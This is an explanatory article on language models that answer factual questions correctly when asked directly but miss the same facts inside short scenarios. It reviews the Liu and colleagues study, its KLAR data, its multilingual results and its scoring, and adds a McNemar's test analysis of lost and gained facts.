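# Contextual mediation failures in large language models: facts answered directly but missed inside a scenario

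## What it means for a language model to answer a factual question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can usually answer a question like "What is the capital of Germany?" *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Liu, Xiong and Schütze, 2026) pairs this question with a short story in which Alex arrives in Germany and heads for the country's political capital, and the model is asked which city Alex goes to. The answer to both questions is Berlin. Models sometimes answer the direct question correctly but get the story wrong. This is hard to explain as ignorance, because the correct direct answer suggests that the model has the fact, and the story requires no other.

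Liu and colleagues call such a case a contextual mediation failure. The model correctly answers the direct query, which names the country and asks for its capital, but fails the mediated query, which asks for the same fact through a scenario. How surprising this is depends on what it means for a program that predicts text to answer a question, and on how researchers decide that an answer is right.

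### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words the rest. To produce text, the program picks one word, adds it to the end of the input and predicts again, until it reaches an end marker. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, but words in other languages often take more.

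This procedure yields answers because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". A model trained on many lists of questions and answers will give "Charles" a high probability as the next word, and once "Charles" is in place, "Darwin" becomes likely. The model has no separate step for looking up the book's author. Unlike a database, which returns the same entry however the request arose, a language model computes each token from all the text before it, so the same fact in different surroundings requires a different computation.

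That computation runs through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to the vector at each position. The running result is the hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one layer's work as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

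Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The term marked MHA comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The term marked FFN comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position by itself. After the last layer, $L$, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

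LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ gives each possible token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

In the direct question, "capital" and "Germany" are almost side by side, so the model has little to connect. In the story, it has to connect "the country's political capital" with a country mentioned in an earlier clause, and then connect Alex's destination with that capital. Attention can make connections of this kind, and Jurafsky and Martin describe components that link a mention of an entity to an earlier mention of the same one.

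### Weights, prompts and closed books

The model's weights are the numbers that determine all these additions. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt, the text that a user supplies, changes only the hidden states, and its effect disappears when the conversation ends. A right answer can therefore draw on both the weights and the prompt. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights, without documents or search.

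*NanoKnow* (2026) shows the difference on nanochat, a family of small open models. Every version answered far more accurately when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The relative gain was smaller on average for larger versions because they had memorized more of their training data. The prompt in the Alex story contains "Germany" but not "Berlin", so the model has to recall the city from its weights.

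Tests of parametric knowledge keep the answer out of the prompt. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this "closed-book question answering", by analogy with an exam for which students must memorize the material. They trained their models further on pairs of questions and answers, then gave them each test question alone. Researchers now usually instruct the model without this further training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tells models to answer from "only your own training-time knowledge" and gives them no access to search.

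Researchers often write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). The subject and relation form the question, and the object is the answer. This makes large tests easy to build, because one question template per relation works for every subject.

The rest of the prompt depends on the kind of model. Training on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually then train it on instructions paired with responses, on human preferences between responses, and on problems with checkable answers. Without this later training, a model may continue a request instead of answering it. For example, when an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another instruction, to explain gravity.

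Testers work around this with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the task and the form of the answer, since Jurafsky and Martin report that even examples with wrong answers can help. Liu and colleagues tested base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and put three examples of the same relation before each test question. For example, a question about Germany's capital followed three solved questions about capitals.

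Instruction-trained models have the opposite weakness. They are suited to answering questions, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that these models may complete an unfinished sentence in several plausible ways that don't state the fact being tested.

Many current models also write intermediate text before the final answer. Calderon and colleagues call this thinking, whether a prompt elicits it or the developers trained the model to do it. Each token of that text becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that thinks about Alex could first write that the capital of Germany is Berlin and then use that fact to answer.

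Thinking before answering helps even when a question seems to require no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one was right. On a set of 1,000 short questions, 903 of which need only a single step, thinking nearly doubled that share for Qwen3-32B at the larger numbers of answers. A score for factual knowledge therefore applies to a model in the mode in which it was tested. Liu and colleagues' models were limited to ten tokens of output, which leaves almost no room for thinking.

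### Deciding that an answer is right

The simplest way to get one answer from a set of probabilities is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It gives the same output each time (barring small numerical differences), and Liu and colleagues use it throughout. However, it hides near misses. In the textbook example, greedy decoding will never produce "the", even though that token has a probability of 0.33. A wrong greedy answer shows that some other token ranked higher than the right one, but not whether the right one was a close second or far down the list. Sampling gives more information about this. Calderon and colleagues draw eight answers to every question and look at the proportion that are correct.

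A person or program then compares the output with the expected answer. Exact-match scoring checks whether the two strings are identical. Liu and colleagues count an output as correct if it begins with the expected answer, so "Berlin" passes and "Alex goes to Berlin" fails. The three solved examples should make the longer form rare, but a story is more likely than a bare question to prompt a full sentence, and anyone comparing the two formats has to account for that.

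Exact matching can substantially understate a model's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues hand-checked 150 answers that it had marked wrong and found that only 62% were real errors. Twenty differed from the expected answer only in phrasing, such as "April 15th" instead of "April 15". Another 20 were right but missing from the answer list. For example, the list gave Florida as the place where the US launches space shuttles, but the model had named a launch complex at the Kennedy Space Center. The remaining 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or a source article. Correcting for these problems raised the model's measured accuracy from the mid-thirties to 57.8%.

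Most recent studies use another language model to compare the answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* gives its grader the question, the verified answers and the model's answer, with instructions to judge meaning and ignore exact wording. Calderon and colleagues have their grader choose among four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct (such as only the year when the answer is a full date) and other, which covers refusals and answers that nobody could verify. They exclude responses with the last two labels, less than 5% of the total, from the score. A model grader would accept "Alex goes to Berlin", but it can also make mistakes of its own, unlike string comparison.

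### Where the isolated question came from

The practice of testing each fact with a single sentence, without further context, comes largely from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel et al., 2019). The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a store of subject-relation-object triples that a user queries by giving a subject and a relation. The nearest equivalent to such a query for the models of the time was a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it fills the gap correctly.

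"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used hand-written templates for its main test, one for each of 41 relations from the database Wikidata. It accepted only single-token answers and had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens. The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right token first for 32.3% of roughly 34,000 facts and in the top ten for about 60%. For relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, as countries and capitals mostly do, it ranked the right token first 74.5% of the time. A wrong answer can rank first by a small margin. When asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT-large ranked Rome ahead of Florence, although their log probabilities were the same to one decimal place.

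Petroni and colleagues noted that other templates did better or worse for some relations, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what the models know. This is a fair way to interpret failures, since a model that misses one template may well succeed on another. But it is still possible to read too much into a success, because a model can fill the gap for Germany and still send Alex to the wrong city. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT-large might only have learned which names tend to occur together, without understanding the sentences.

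### What isolated questions leave out

The format outlasted the gap-filling models. Liu and colleagues describe most tests of factual knowledge as "decontextualized", with the entity named and the fact requested directly. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) raise a different objection, arguing that tests with predefined questions suffer from availability bias because they can measure only the facts their designers thought to ask about. A model may contain many facts that the questions do not cover, and a high score on them does not imply broad knowledge.

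The required form of the answer narrows the choice further. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examines SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short questions, each of which must have "a single, indisputable answer". The founding year of the Colombian municipality of Sonsón fits that rule because a written source records an official date. Knowledge that is contested or passed on by word of mouth fits less easily. *Whose Facts Count?* criticizes readers for taking a score on this one task as evidence of what a model knows in general, but does not claim that SimpleQA systematically excludes contested or oral knowledge.

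Giordano and Razniewski propose testing models without specific questions. They give a model the name of an entity, ask for all the facts it can state as triples, and compare the list with a reference collection built from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support, and coverage is the share of reference facts that the model's list contains or implies. In September and October 2026 they tested 20 models on 500 entities. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, though newer models from the same companies had overtaken both by then. Gemini 3 Flash had the best combined score, with 64.0% precision and 34.9% coverage. GPT-5 Nano reached 92.8% precision but covered only 8.9% of the reference facts.

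Low coverage is weak evidence of missing knowledge. The reference collection holds about 110 facts per entity, but under the prompt, 5 or 10 may be enough for a less popular subject. Asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's coverage only from 20.7% to 27.4%. Coverage also depends on whether the model answers at all. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 entities at its lowest thinking effort and for 15 at its highest, and GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training. The language model they used as a grader agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Giordano and Razniewski define knowledge by what a model outputs, acknowledge that other definitions exist, and cite evidence that models may express different knowledge in artificial tests than in ordinary use.

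Unlike the isolated question, the open-ended prompt does not ask about a relation chosen by the designer, but it still names the entity and asks for facts about it. Alex's trip to the German capital tests what neither format does: whether the fact is still available when the text is about a traveller and the country is only part of the setting.

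## The direct question and the same fact inside a scenario

The main evidence on stories like Alex's comes from the paper that introduced them, which Liu and colleagues posted in January 2026. They tested nine models in five languages on 1,742 facts, using a direct question and a short scenario for each relation. The models usually did worse in the scenario, but the drop varied greatly by relation, and for a few relations they did better in the scenario.

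### How the scenarios work

A mediated query consists of a context sentence followed by a question, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$c(e, n) \parallel q(r, n)$$

Here $e$ is the entity the fact is about, $r$ is the relation, and $n$ is the name of a character. The bars join the two pieces of text. The context sentence $c$ places the entity in a situation with the character, and the question $q$ asks for the object of the relation by referring back to the character. In Alex's story, $e$ is Germany, $r$ is "capital" and $n$ is Alex. The character only links the two sentences, so the answer would still be Berlin with a different traveller.

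There is one template of this kind for each of nine relations. The table gives four of them, slightly shortened, beside the direct questions.

| Relation | Direct question | Scenario | Question about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Where is *e*'s capital located? | *n* arrives in *e* and heads to the country's political capital. | Which city does *n* go to? |
| Headquarters location | Where is the headquarters of *e*? | *n* enters the lobby of *e*'s headquarters. | Which city is *n* in right now? |
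| Native language | What is the native language of *e*? | *n* finds a private letter that *e* wrote to family as a child. | If the author used their native language, which language does *n* see? |
| Continent | Which continent is *e* located in? | *n* is planning a trip to *e*. | Which continent will *n* be traveling to? |

Every scenario still names the entity. "Germany" appears in Alex's story just as it does in the direct question, so the model doesn't have to infer which country the story is about. The question is the indirect part, though Liu and colleagues describe the entity as introduced "indirectly". The model has to use the earlier sentence to interpret "Which city does Alex go to?"

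The formula places the relation in the question, which fits some templates better than others. The continent template follows this pattern. The capital and headquarters templates mention the relation in the scenario, and their questions ask only for a city. The template for spoken languages never states the relation. Its character receives a voice message from a person, and the model has to name the language the character hears. The nine scenarios therefore differ in how much the model has to infer, as well as in the fact they ask for.

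### The KLAR facts

The facts come from KLAR, a dataset that Wang, Adel and colleagues built in *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) to compare a model's factual answers across languages. They started from BMLAMA17, an older multilingual collection. Many of its sentences had the missing object in the middle, which suits gap-filling models but not models that can only continue a text. Many of its relations also had several correct answers. For example, a country usually borders more than one other country, so accepting only one neighbour would be wrong.

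Wang and colleagues turned the sentences into questions that end with "The answer is:", so that the object comes last. They removed relations with several correct answers and relations with fewer than 30 facts, which left 2,619 facts in 20 relations, each in 17 languages. GPT-3.5 identified the relations, drafted five English templates for each one and translated them. The researchers checked the English templates by hand, reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions, and translated the others back into English to look for errors. *PolyFact* (2026), which compares training methods for recall across languages, uses this dataset, KLAR, as its test of free-form answers.

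Liu and colleagues kept nine of the 20 relations and five of the 17 languages: English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Of the 1,742 facts, 602 are about official languages, but only 51 are about headquarters and 35 about manufacturers. Each manufacturer fact makes up almost three percent of its relation, so a difference of five or six percentage points there amounts to two facts.

There are more facts about capitals (336) than countries in the world because KLAR also includes states and regions such as Texas and Andalusia, and former countries such as West Germany. These fit awkwardly into a scenario about "the country's political capital".

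The official-language facts have a different weakness. In English, all nine models answered between 64.6% and 67.9% of the direct questions correctly, and the smallest Llama model tied with the largest Gemma model at 66.3%. Models of such different sizes probably score alike because a country can have several official languages, but the scoring accepts only one. A third of the test facts may therefore be a poor guide to what a model can recall in either format.

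### Models, scoring and invented names

The nine models are base versions of Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion weights), Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion). Before each scenario, the model saw three randomly drawn solved examples, which were presumably scenarios too. If so, it had already seen the pattern three times, and unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain a wrong answer.

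The scoring checks for the whole expected answer. Checking only the first token would have been simpler but less reliable, especially outside English. When Wang and colleagues asked in Chinese, BLOOM, an older multilingual model, placed Antarctica's Vinson Massif in South America. The Chinese names for Antarctica and South America start with the same token, so a first-token check would have marked the answer as correct.

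Common names have associations that could affect a model's answer. If the character who finds the letter has a typical Japanese name, for instance, a model might be more likely to answer Japanese when asked what language the letter is in, whoever wrote it. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.2 to invent names for the characters. They looked up each name with Infini-gram, a tool that counts how often a sequence of tokens occurs in very large text collections, and kept only those that did not occur in any of the collections.

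This makes it unlikely but not impossible that the models had learned anything about the names. The developers have not published the models' training data, so Infini-gram could search only other collections. An invented name can also resemble real ones, since the model processes it as a series of familiar tokens. A later experiment with real names, described below, gives some idea of how much this matters.

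Liu and colleagues wrote the templates in English. ChatGPT-5.2 translated the scenarios into the other four languages, and native speakers checked the results.

### Results in English

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers in English for each relation, averaged over the nine models using Liu and colleagues' published accuracy figures.

| Relation | Facts | Direct query | Mediated query | Difference |
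|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 336 | 90.3 | 85.0 | −5.3 |
| Headquarters location | 51 | 81.3 | 76.5 | −4.8 |
| Native language | 130 | 94.9 | 90.8 | −4.1 |
| Capital of | 212 | 81.6 | 78.6 | −3.0 |
| Languages spoken | 104 | 82.0 | 80.8 | −1.2 |
| Official language | 602 | 66.3 | 65.6 | −0.7 |
| Country of citizenship | 60 | 78.0 | 79.3 | +1.3 |
| Continent | 212 | 90.6 | 91.9 | +1.3 |
| Manufacturer | 35 | 71.1 | 74.9 | +3.8 |

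In English, mediation lowers recall for six of the nine relations and raises it for three, and only four fall by three points or more. Liu and colleagues' claim that mediation consistently lowers recall is therefore a bit strong for English. Still, the losses are larger than the gains overall, and the relations that lose most include some of the best-known facts in the set. Models that answer 90% of direct questions about capitals correctly clearly have most of these facts, but they get noticeably fewer of them right in the story.

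Some drops were much larger than the averages. On native languages, the smallest Llama model fell from 93.8% on the direct questions to 79.2% in the scenarios. On capitals, the largest Gemma model fell from 92.6% to 80.4%. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored the same in both formats on continents (93.4%) and on headquarters (90.2%).

The clearest improvement is for manufacturers, where seven of the nine models did better in the scenario than on the direct question and the other two did equally well. The character picks up a product to contact customer service, and the model has to name the company to contact "as the manufacturer". Liu and colleagues suggest that context can sometimes help a model settle on the intended meaning. This is plausible, because customer service suggests a company, whereas the direct question could also suggest a country or a factory. But with only 35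 facts, the average gain is little more than one extra correct answer per model.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Liu and colleagues report that larger models lose less accuracy in the scenario than smaller ones do. They find a clear trend in the Llama and Gemma families but only a weak one in Qwen.

The English figures fit this description when all nine relations are pooled and each fact is counted once. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model falls from 78.2% on the direct questions to 74.6% in the scenarios, and the 8-billion version only from 81.5% to 80.1%. The smallest Gemma model falls from 77.7% to 73.9%, and the largest from 81.2% to 78.7%. The Qwen models show almost no gap. The smallest loses 0.7 points, and the two larger ones do about half a point better in the scenarios.

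Capitals go against the trend. In Llama, the drop shrinks from 7.2 points in the smallest model to 2.1 points in the two larger ones. In Gemma, it grows from 5.7 points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 11.6 in the 4-billion model and 12.2 in the 12-billion model. The larger Gemma models name more capitals correctly than the smallest one when asked directly, but slightly fewer when the question is part of the story. The largest Qwen model also has the biggest drop in its family, at 5.1 points.

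Increasing model size is therefore least reliable as a fix in the example that best illustrates the phenomenon, a traveller heading for a capital city. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not explain robustness, and suggest that model families differ in how they represent and access facts. The accuracy figures are consistent with this suggestion but don't test it. The same figures could arise if the Gemma and Llama models stored capitals in the same way but interpreted this scenario differently.

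### Results in other languages

Outside English, the models start from a lower level and often lose more. For facts about native languages, accuracy falls in all five languages, with an average drop across the nine models of 4.1 points in English, 5.9 in Japanese, 7.0 in Chinese, 8.0 in Arabic and 10.6 in Korean. In Arabic, the smallest Llama model fell from 60.0% on the direct questions to 35.4% in the scenarios, losing about two in five of its correct answers. The largest Gemma model did far better on the same facts but still fell from 92.3% to 86.2%.

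A possible reason is that, when asked directly in languages other than English, small models often give the right answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives. A small disturbance could then put another answer first. Liu and colleagues don't report the probabilities, so this is a guess.

The results for manufacturer facts suggest that wording matters too. Average accuracy on these facts was higher in the scenario than on the direct question by 3.8 points in English and 5.4 in Chinese. In Japanese it was 8.0 points lower, and all nine models did worse. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, gained one correct answer in English but dropped from 82.9% to 65.7% in Japanese. The 35 facts and the story are the same in each language, so the relation alone can't explain the improvement in English. The Japanese translation may be less natural, or the models may be less able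 to follow this kind of text in Japanese.

Average accuracy on continents is also stable in Japanese, at 65.8% for the direct questions and 65.3% for the scenarios. Individual models changed more, and in both directions. The smallest Llama model gained more than ten points in the scenarios (from 51.9% to 62.3%), while the 8-billion-parameter version lost about five.

### Why continents might be easier

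Liu and colleagues suggest that models still name continents accurately inside a scenario because there are so few possible answers. A model that has to name a city can choose from thousands, and the scenario may make some wrong ones more likely. A weak association between Kenya and Africa is enough to get the continent right, but not the capital.

In support, they cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looked for neurons (the individual units of a network) that respond to one relation regardless of the entity. The researchers set the output of such neurons to zero in two Llama 2 models and measured how many facts were lost. Some relations were much more sensitive than others. In the smaller model, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations that stars belong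 to from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were switched off. The researchers guessed that a relation with fewer distinct answers may depend on fewer neurons.

This is rather weak support, because the link between the number of answers and the number of neurons was only a hypothesis and the experiment did not involve scenarios. If anything, the experiment suggests that relations with few answers are easier to disrupt, at least by damaging the network. It does not show that they should be harder to disrupt by changing the text.

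The results on native languages are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. There are far fewer common languages than cities, so the hypothesis predicts a fairly small drop, but native language is among the three most sensitive relations. Questions about official and spoken languages have similar answers, yet show much smaller drops in English. A better test would vary the number of plausible answers while keeping the scenario the same, for example by asking about the continent, country and city of one destination.

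### Replacing the invented names with real ones

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on who the character is. For each of the five languages, they collected 50 common personal names, half female and half male, in the original script and in Latin letters.

First, they replaced the invented names in each language with real names from that language. Chinese queries, for example, received Chinese names in Chinese characters. Accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, with no consistent pattern across models and languages. Chinese names brought small gains for the Llama models but not for the other model families.

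In the second experiment, all the queries were in English and only the origin of the name changed, which separates the effect of the name from that of the language. Accuracy varied very little with the name's origin. For five of the models, the table gives the accuracy with English names and the change in points for names of each other origin.

| Model | Accuracy with English names | Arabic names | Japanese names | Korean names | Chinese names |
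|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 73.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| LLaMA-8B | 79.7 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-4B | 80.1 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.7 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The largest spread in accuracy between names among the nine models is 1.1 points, for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the name matters much less than the surrounding context. That conclusion is reasonable for the smallest Llama and Gemma models, whose accuracy falls by almost four points when the scenario replaces the direct question. The comparison is less clear for Qwen, because its gap between the two formats in English is no larger than the variation between names.

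Seven of the nine models did worse with Arabic names than with English ones. The average difference is only 0.4 points, and I would expect some differences of this size by chance, so this is weak evidence of bias.

The averages also combine all nine relations, so they could hide an effect in one of them. If a name does bias a model towards a particular language, one would look for this in the letter scenario, but Liu and colleagues do not break down this experiment by relation.

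### How far the results reach

The biggest limitation is that each relation has only one scenario. When accuracy on capitals falls, the cause could be mediation in general or something about the sentence in which a traveller "heads to" a capital. Several scenarios for the same relation would help to tell these apart. KLAR has five direct templates per relation, but Liu and colleagues used only one, so they didn't measure how much accuracy varies between direct wordings. A drop of five points means more if rewording the direct question moves accuracy by one point than if it moves it by four. They also used a single random seed to choose the solved examples.

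Another limitation is that all nine models are small by current standards, and none had a chance to reason before answering. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out closed models, which may cope better. The overall trend with size also suggests this, although Gemma's results on capitals are a reason not to extrapolate too confidently.

As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have given stronger models mediated queries of this kind. Two studies from the second half of 2026 come fairly close, and both find that newer models can answer a question about a fact and then fail to use that fact elsewhere.

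Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that broadly fits both people, added one fact that rules out one of them, and asked which scientist it describes. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant facts about each candidate. Over 2,925 biographies, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors remained even where the model had answered the separate questions correctly. However, the model has to recall the relevant facts, compare both people with the whole description, and notice which detail excludes one of them, and a failure could come from any of those steps.

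In the other study, *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) examined what models leave out about nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border. They asked yes/no questions about a community's ties across the border and, in separate conversations, open questions about the same subject. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often confirmed a tie when asked directly but then described the community as if it belonged to a single country. Across all open answers, whether or not the model had confirmed the tie, this single-country framing appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. Unlike sending Alex to Munich, which is wrong, an account that omits a cross-border tie can still be accurate in everything it includes. A yes/no question is also an easier test of knowledge than one that requires the model to produce a name.

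## What a failed pair does and does not show

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% on the direct questions to 85% in the scenarios, it has failed at least 5% of the pairs. It may have failed many more, because facts it gets right only in the scenario can offset the failures. Counting contextual mediation failures therefore requires comparing the two answers for each fact.

Call a fact lost if the model gets it right when asked directly and wrong in the scenario. Each lost fact is a contextual mediation failure. A gained fact is the reverse, wrong directly and right in the scenario. The two accuracy figures reveal only the difference between these counts:

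$$\text{lost} - \text{gained} = \text{correct directly} - \text{correct in the scenario}$$

On continents, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 198 of 212 English facts right in each format. These may be the same 198 facts, or the model may have missed as many as 14 of them in the scenario and got an equal number of others right only there.

### Counting the lost facts

Liu and colleagues report the number of lost facts in English for the three most affected relations: capitals, native languages and headquarters. They don't report the number of gained facts, but it can be calculated from the accuracies. Gemma-3-12B named 92.6% of the 336 capitals correctly when asked directly and 80.4% in the scenario, or 311 and 270 facts. (One fact is worth 0.3 percentage points, so only one whole number fits each percentage.) The model got 41 fewer facts right in the scenario but lost 43,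 so it must have gained 2.

The conditional failure rate is the share of directly known facts that the model loses:

$$\text{conditional failure rate} = \frac{\text{lost}}{\text{correct directly}}$$

For Gemma-3-12B this is 43 out of 311, or about 14%. The rate leaves out the 25 capitals the model got wrong when asked directly, because a wrong answer about one of those in the scenario could reflect missing knowledge. The table gives the same rate for all nine models.

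| Model | Correct directly | Correct in the scenario | Lost | Gained | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 303 | 279 | 33 | 9 | 10.9% |
| LLaMA-3B | 305 | 298 | 14 | 7 | 4.6% |
| LLaMA-8B | 309 | 302 | 13 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Qwen-1.7B | 296 | 288 | 23 | 15 | 7.8% |
| Qwen-4B | 301 | 304 | 10 | 13 | 3.3% |
| Qwen-8B | 304 | 287 | 26 | 9 | 8.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 294 | 275 | 30 | 11 | 10.2% |
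| Gemma-3-4B | 306 | 267 | 45 | 6 | 14.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 311 | 270 | 43 | 2 | 13.8% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many facts a model answers correctly when asked directly but misses in the scenario, because gains on other facts offset these losses. Qwen-4B got three more capitals right in the scenario than it did directly, but it gained 13 and lost ten. Qwen-1.7B and LLaMA-3B had similar net drops of eight and seven capitals, but Qwen-1.7B lost 23 and LLaMA-3B lost 14.

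The headquarters facts show the same thing on a smaller scale. Qwen-1.7B got 36 of 51 right in each format, but it lost three facts and gained three others. LLaMA-8B got 46 right in each format and lost none, so it answered the same facts correctly both times.

The same problem arises in comparisons between models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports practically identical scores for a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B on the commonsense test Winogrande. Yet on 241 questions only one of the two was right, one model on 121 of them and the other on 120.

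### Could the losses be chance?

When a model barely prefers the right answer, almost any rewording can change its output. Counting lost facts selects the cases where the model happened to answer the direct question correctly. Gained facts, which the model misses when asked directly but gets right in the scenario, provide a rough check on this because the same instability produces them too. If the scenario were no harder than the direct question, a model should gain about as many facts as it loses.

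McNemar's test turns this idea into a probability. It ignores all the facts on which the two formats agree and treats each remaining fact as the toss of a fair coin, which lands on "lost" or "gained". With $n$ such facts, of which the rarer kind makes up $m$, the exact two-sided version gives

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

(If the two counts are equal, $p$ is 1.) The result is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the split were due only to chance. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods tried on 20 problems. The new method solves eight that the old one got wrong and fails one that the old one got right. The other 11 problems don't enter the formula, which gives $2 \times (1 + 9)/512$, or about 0.04.

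For Gemma-3-12B's 43 lost and 2 gained capitals, $p$ is about 6 in 100 billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation. LLaMA-1B lost 10 of the 39 headquarters facts it had answered directly, a failure rate of 26%, but it also gained 4. Fourteen fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. LLaMA-1B's failure rate is almost twice Gemma's, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the headquarters relation has only 51 facts.

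On capitals, five of the nine models lost significantly more facts than they gained: the three Gemma models, the smallest Llama and the largest Qwen (all $p$ < 0.01). For the other four, $p$ was above 0.15. Qwen-4B's 10 losses and 13 gains are about what instability alone would produce ($p$ = 0.68), although each loss still meets the definition of a contextual mediation failure. The two larger Llama models each lost about twice as many capitals as they gained. That could be a small real effect, but it would take more facts to tell.

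Nine models, nine relations and five languages make 405 possible comparisons, and up to 20 or so could have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. *FutureBench* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare prompts on the same 902 questions, addresses this by naming one primary comparison and treating the others as exploratory. Gemma's result on capitals would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons.

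Even so, the test can only rule out chance. A tiny $p$ means that this one template is harder for Gemma than this direct question, but it doesn't show which feature of the template makes it harder.

### Three changes at once

The capital scenario changes the reference (the question depends on the previous sentence), the framing (a story instead of a request for information) and the wording of the relation ("the country's political capital" instead of "Germany's capital"). Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could cause a model to miss the fact.

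The mix of changes varies between templates. For the relation "capital of", a scenario introducing a city is followed by the question "Which country or state is this city the capital of?" The relation is worded almost as it is in the direct question. The main differences are that the question refers to the city as "this city" instead of by name, and that the scenario briefly describes someone arriving there. Accuracy still fell by an average of three points, which is some evidence that rewording the relation isn't the only cause of failures.

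The official-language scenario comes closer to asking for a different fact. The direct question asks for a country's official language, while the scenario asks which "de jure official language" a business traveller should use on local government forms. "De jure" excludes languages official only by custom, and "local" could mean a regional language is wanted. In a country with several official languages, the best language for the forms may depend on where the traveller is.

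### The capital of which country?

The capital template has a more serious ambiguity, because KLAR's subjects include states, regions and former countries. The United Nations has 193 members, so if KLAR lists each of its 336 subjects only once, at least 143 of them are not current members. Besides Texas and Andalusia, Wang and colleagues' printed examples include Arizona, Rhineland-Palatinate, Vichy France and the Byzantine Empire.

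The direct question is clear for Texas, Andalusia and Rhineland-Palatinate. The capital of Texas, for example, is Austin. In the scenario, however, Alex arrives in Texas and "heads to the country's political capital". Texas is not a country, so a careful reader could well send Alex to Washington, D.C. Exact matching would mark that answer wrong and count the fact as a contextual mediation failure, even though the model had recalled Austin and understood the story. Similarly, Madrid is a sensible answer for Andalusia, where the expected answer is Seville, and Berlin is a sensible answer for Rhineland-Palatinate, where the expected answer is Mainz.

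There are more than enough such subjects to account for all 43 of Gemma-3-12B's lost capitals. The ambiguity could also help explain why the larger Gemma models lose more capitals than the smallest one, if their answers are more likely to reflect the fact that Texas belongs to a larger country.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Gemma-3-12B gave 66 wrong answers in the scenario in total, so it must have given the expected answer for at least 77 of the 143 or more subjects that aren't UN members. Qwen-4B was tested on the same subjects and lost only ten facts. The three solved examples before each question probably help too, since they come from the same list and often include a state or region with its own capital as the answer.

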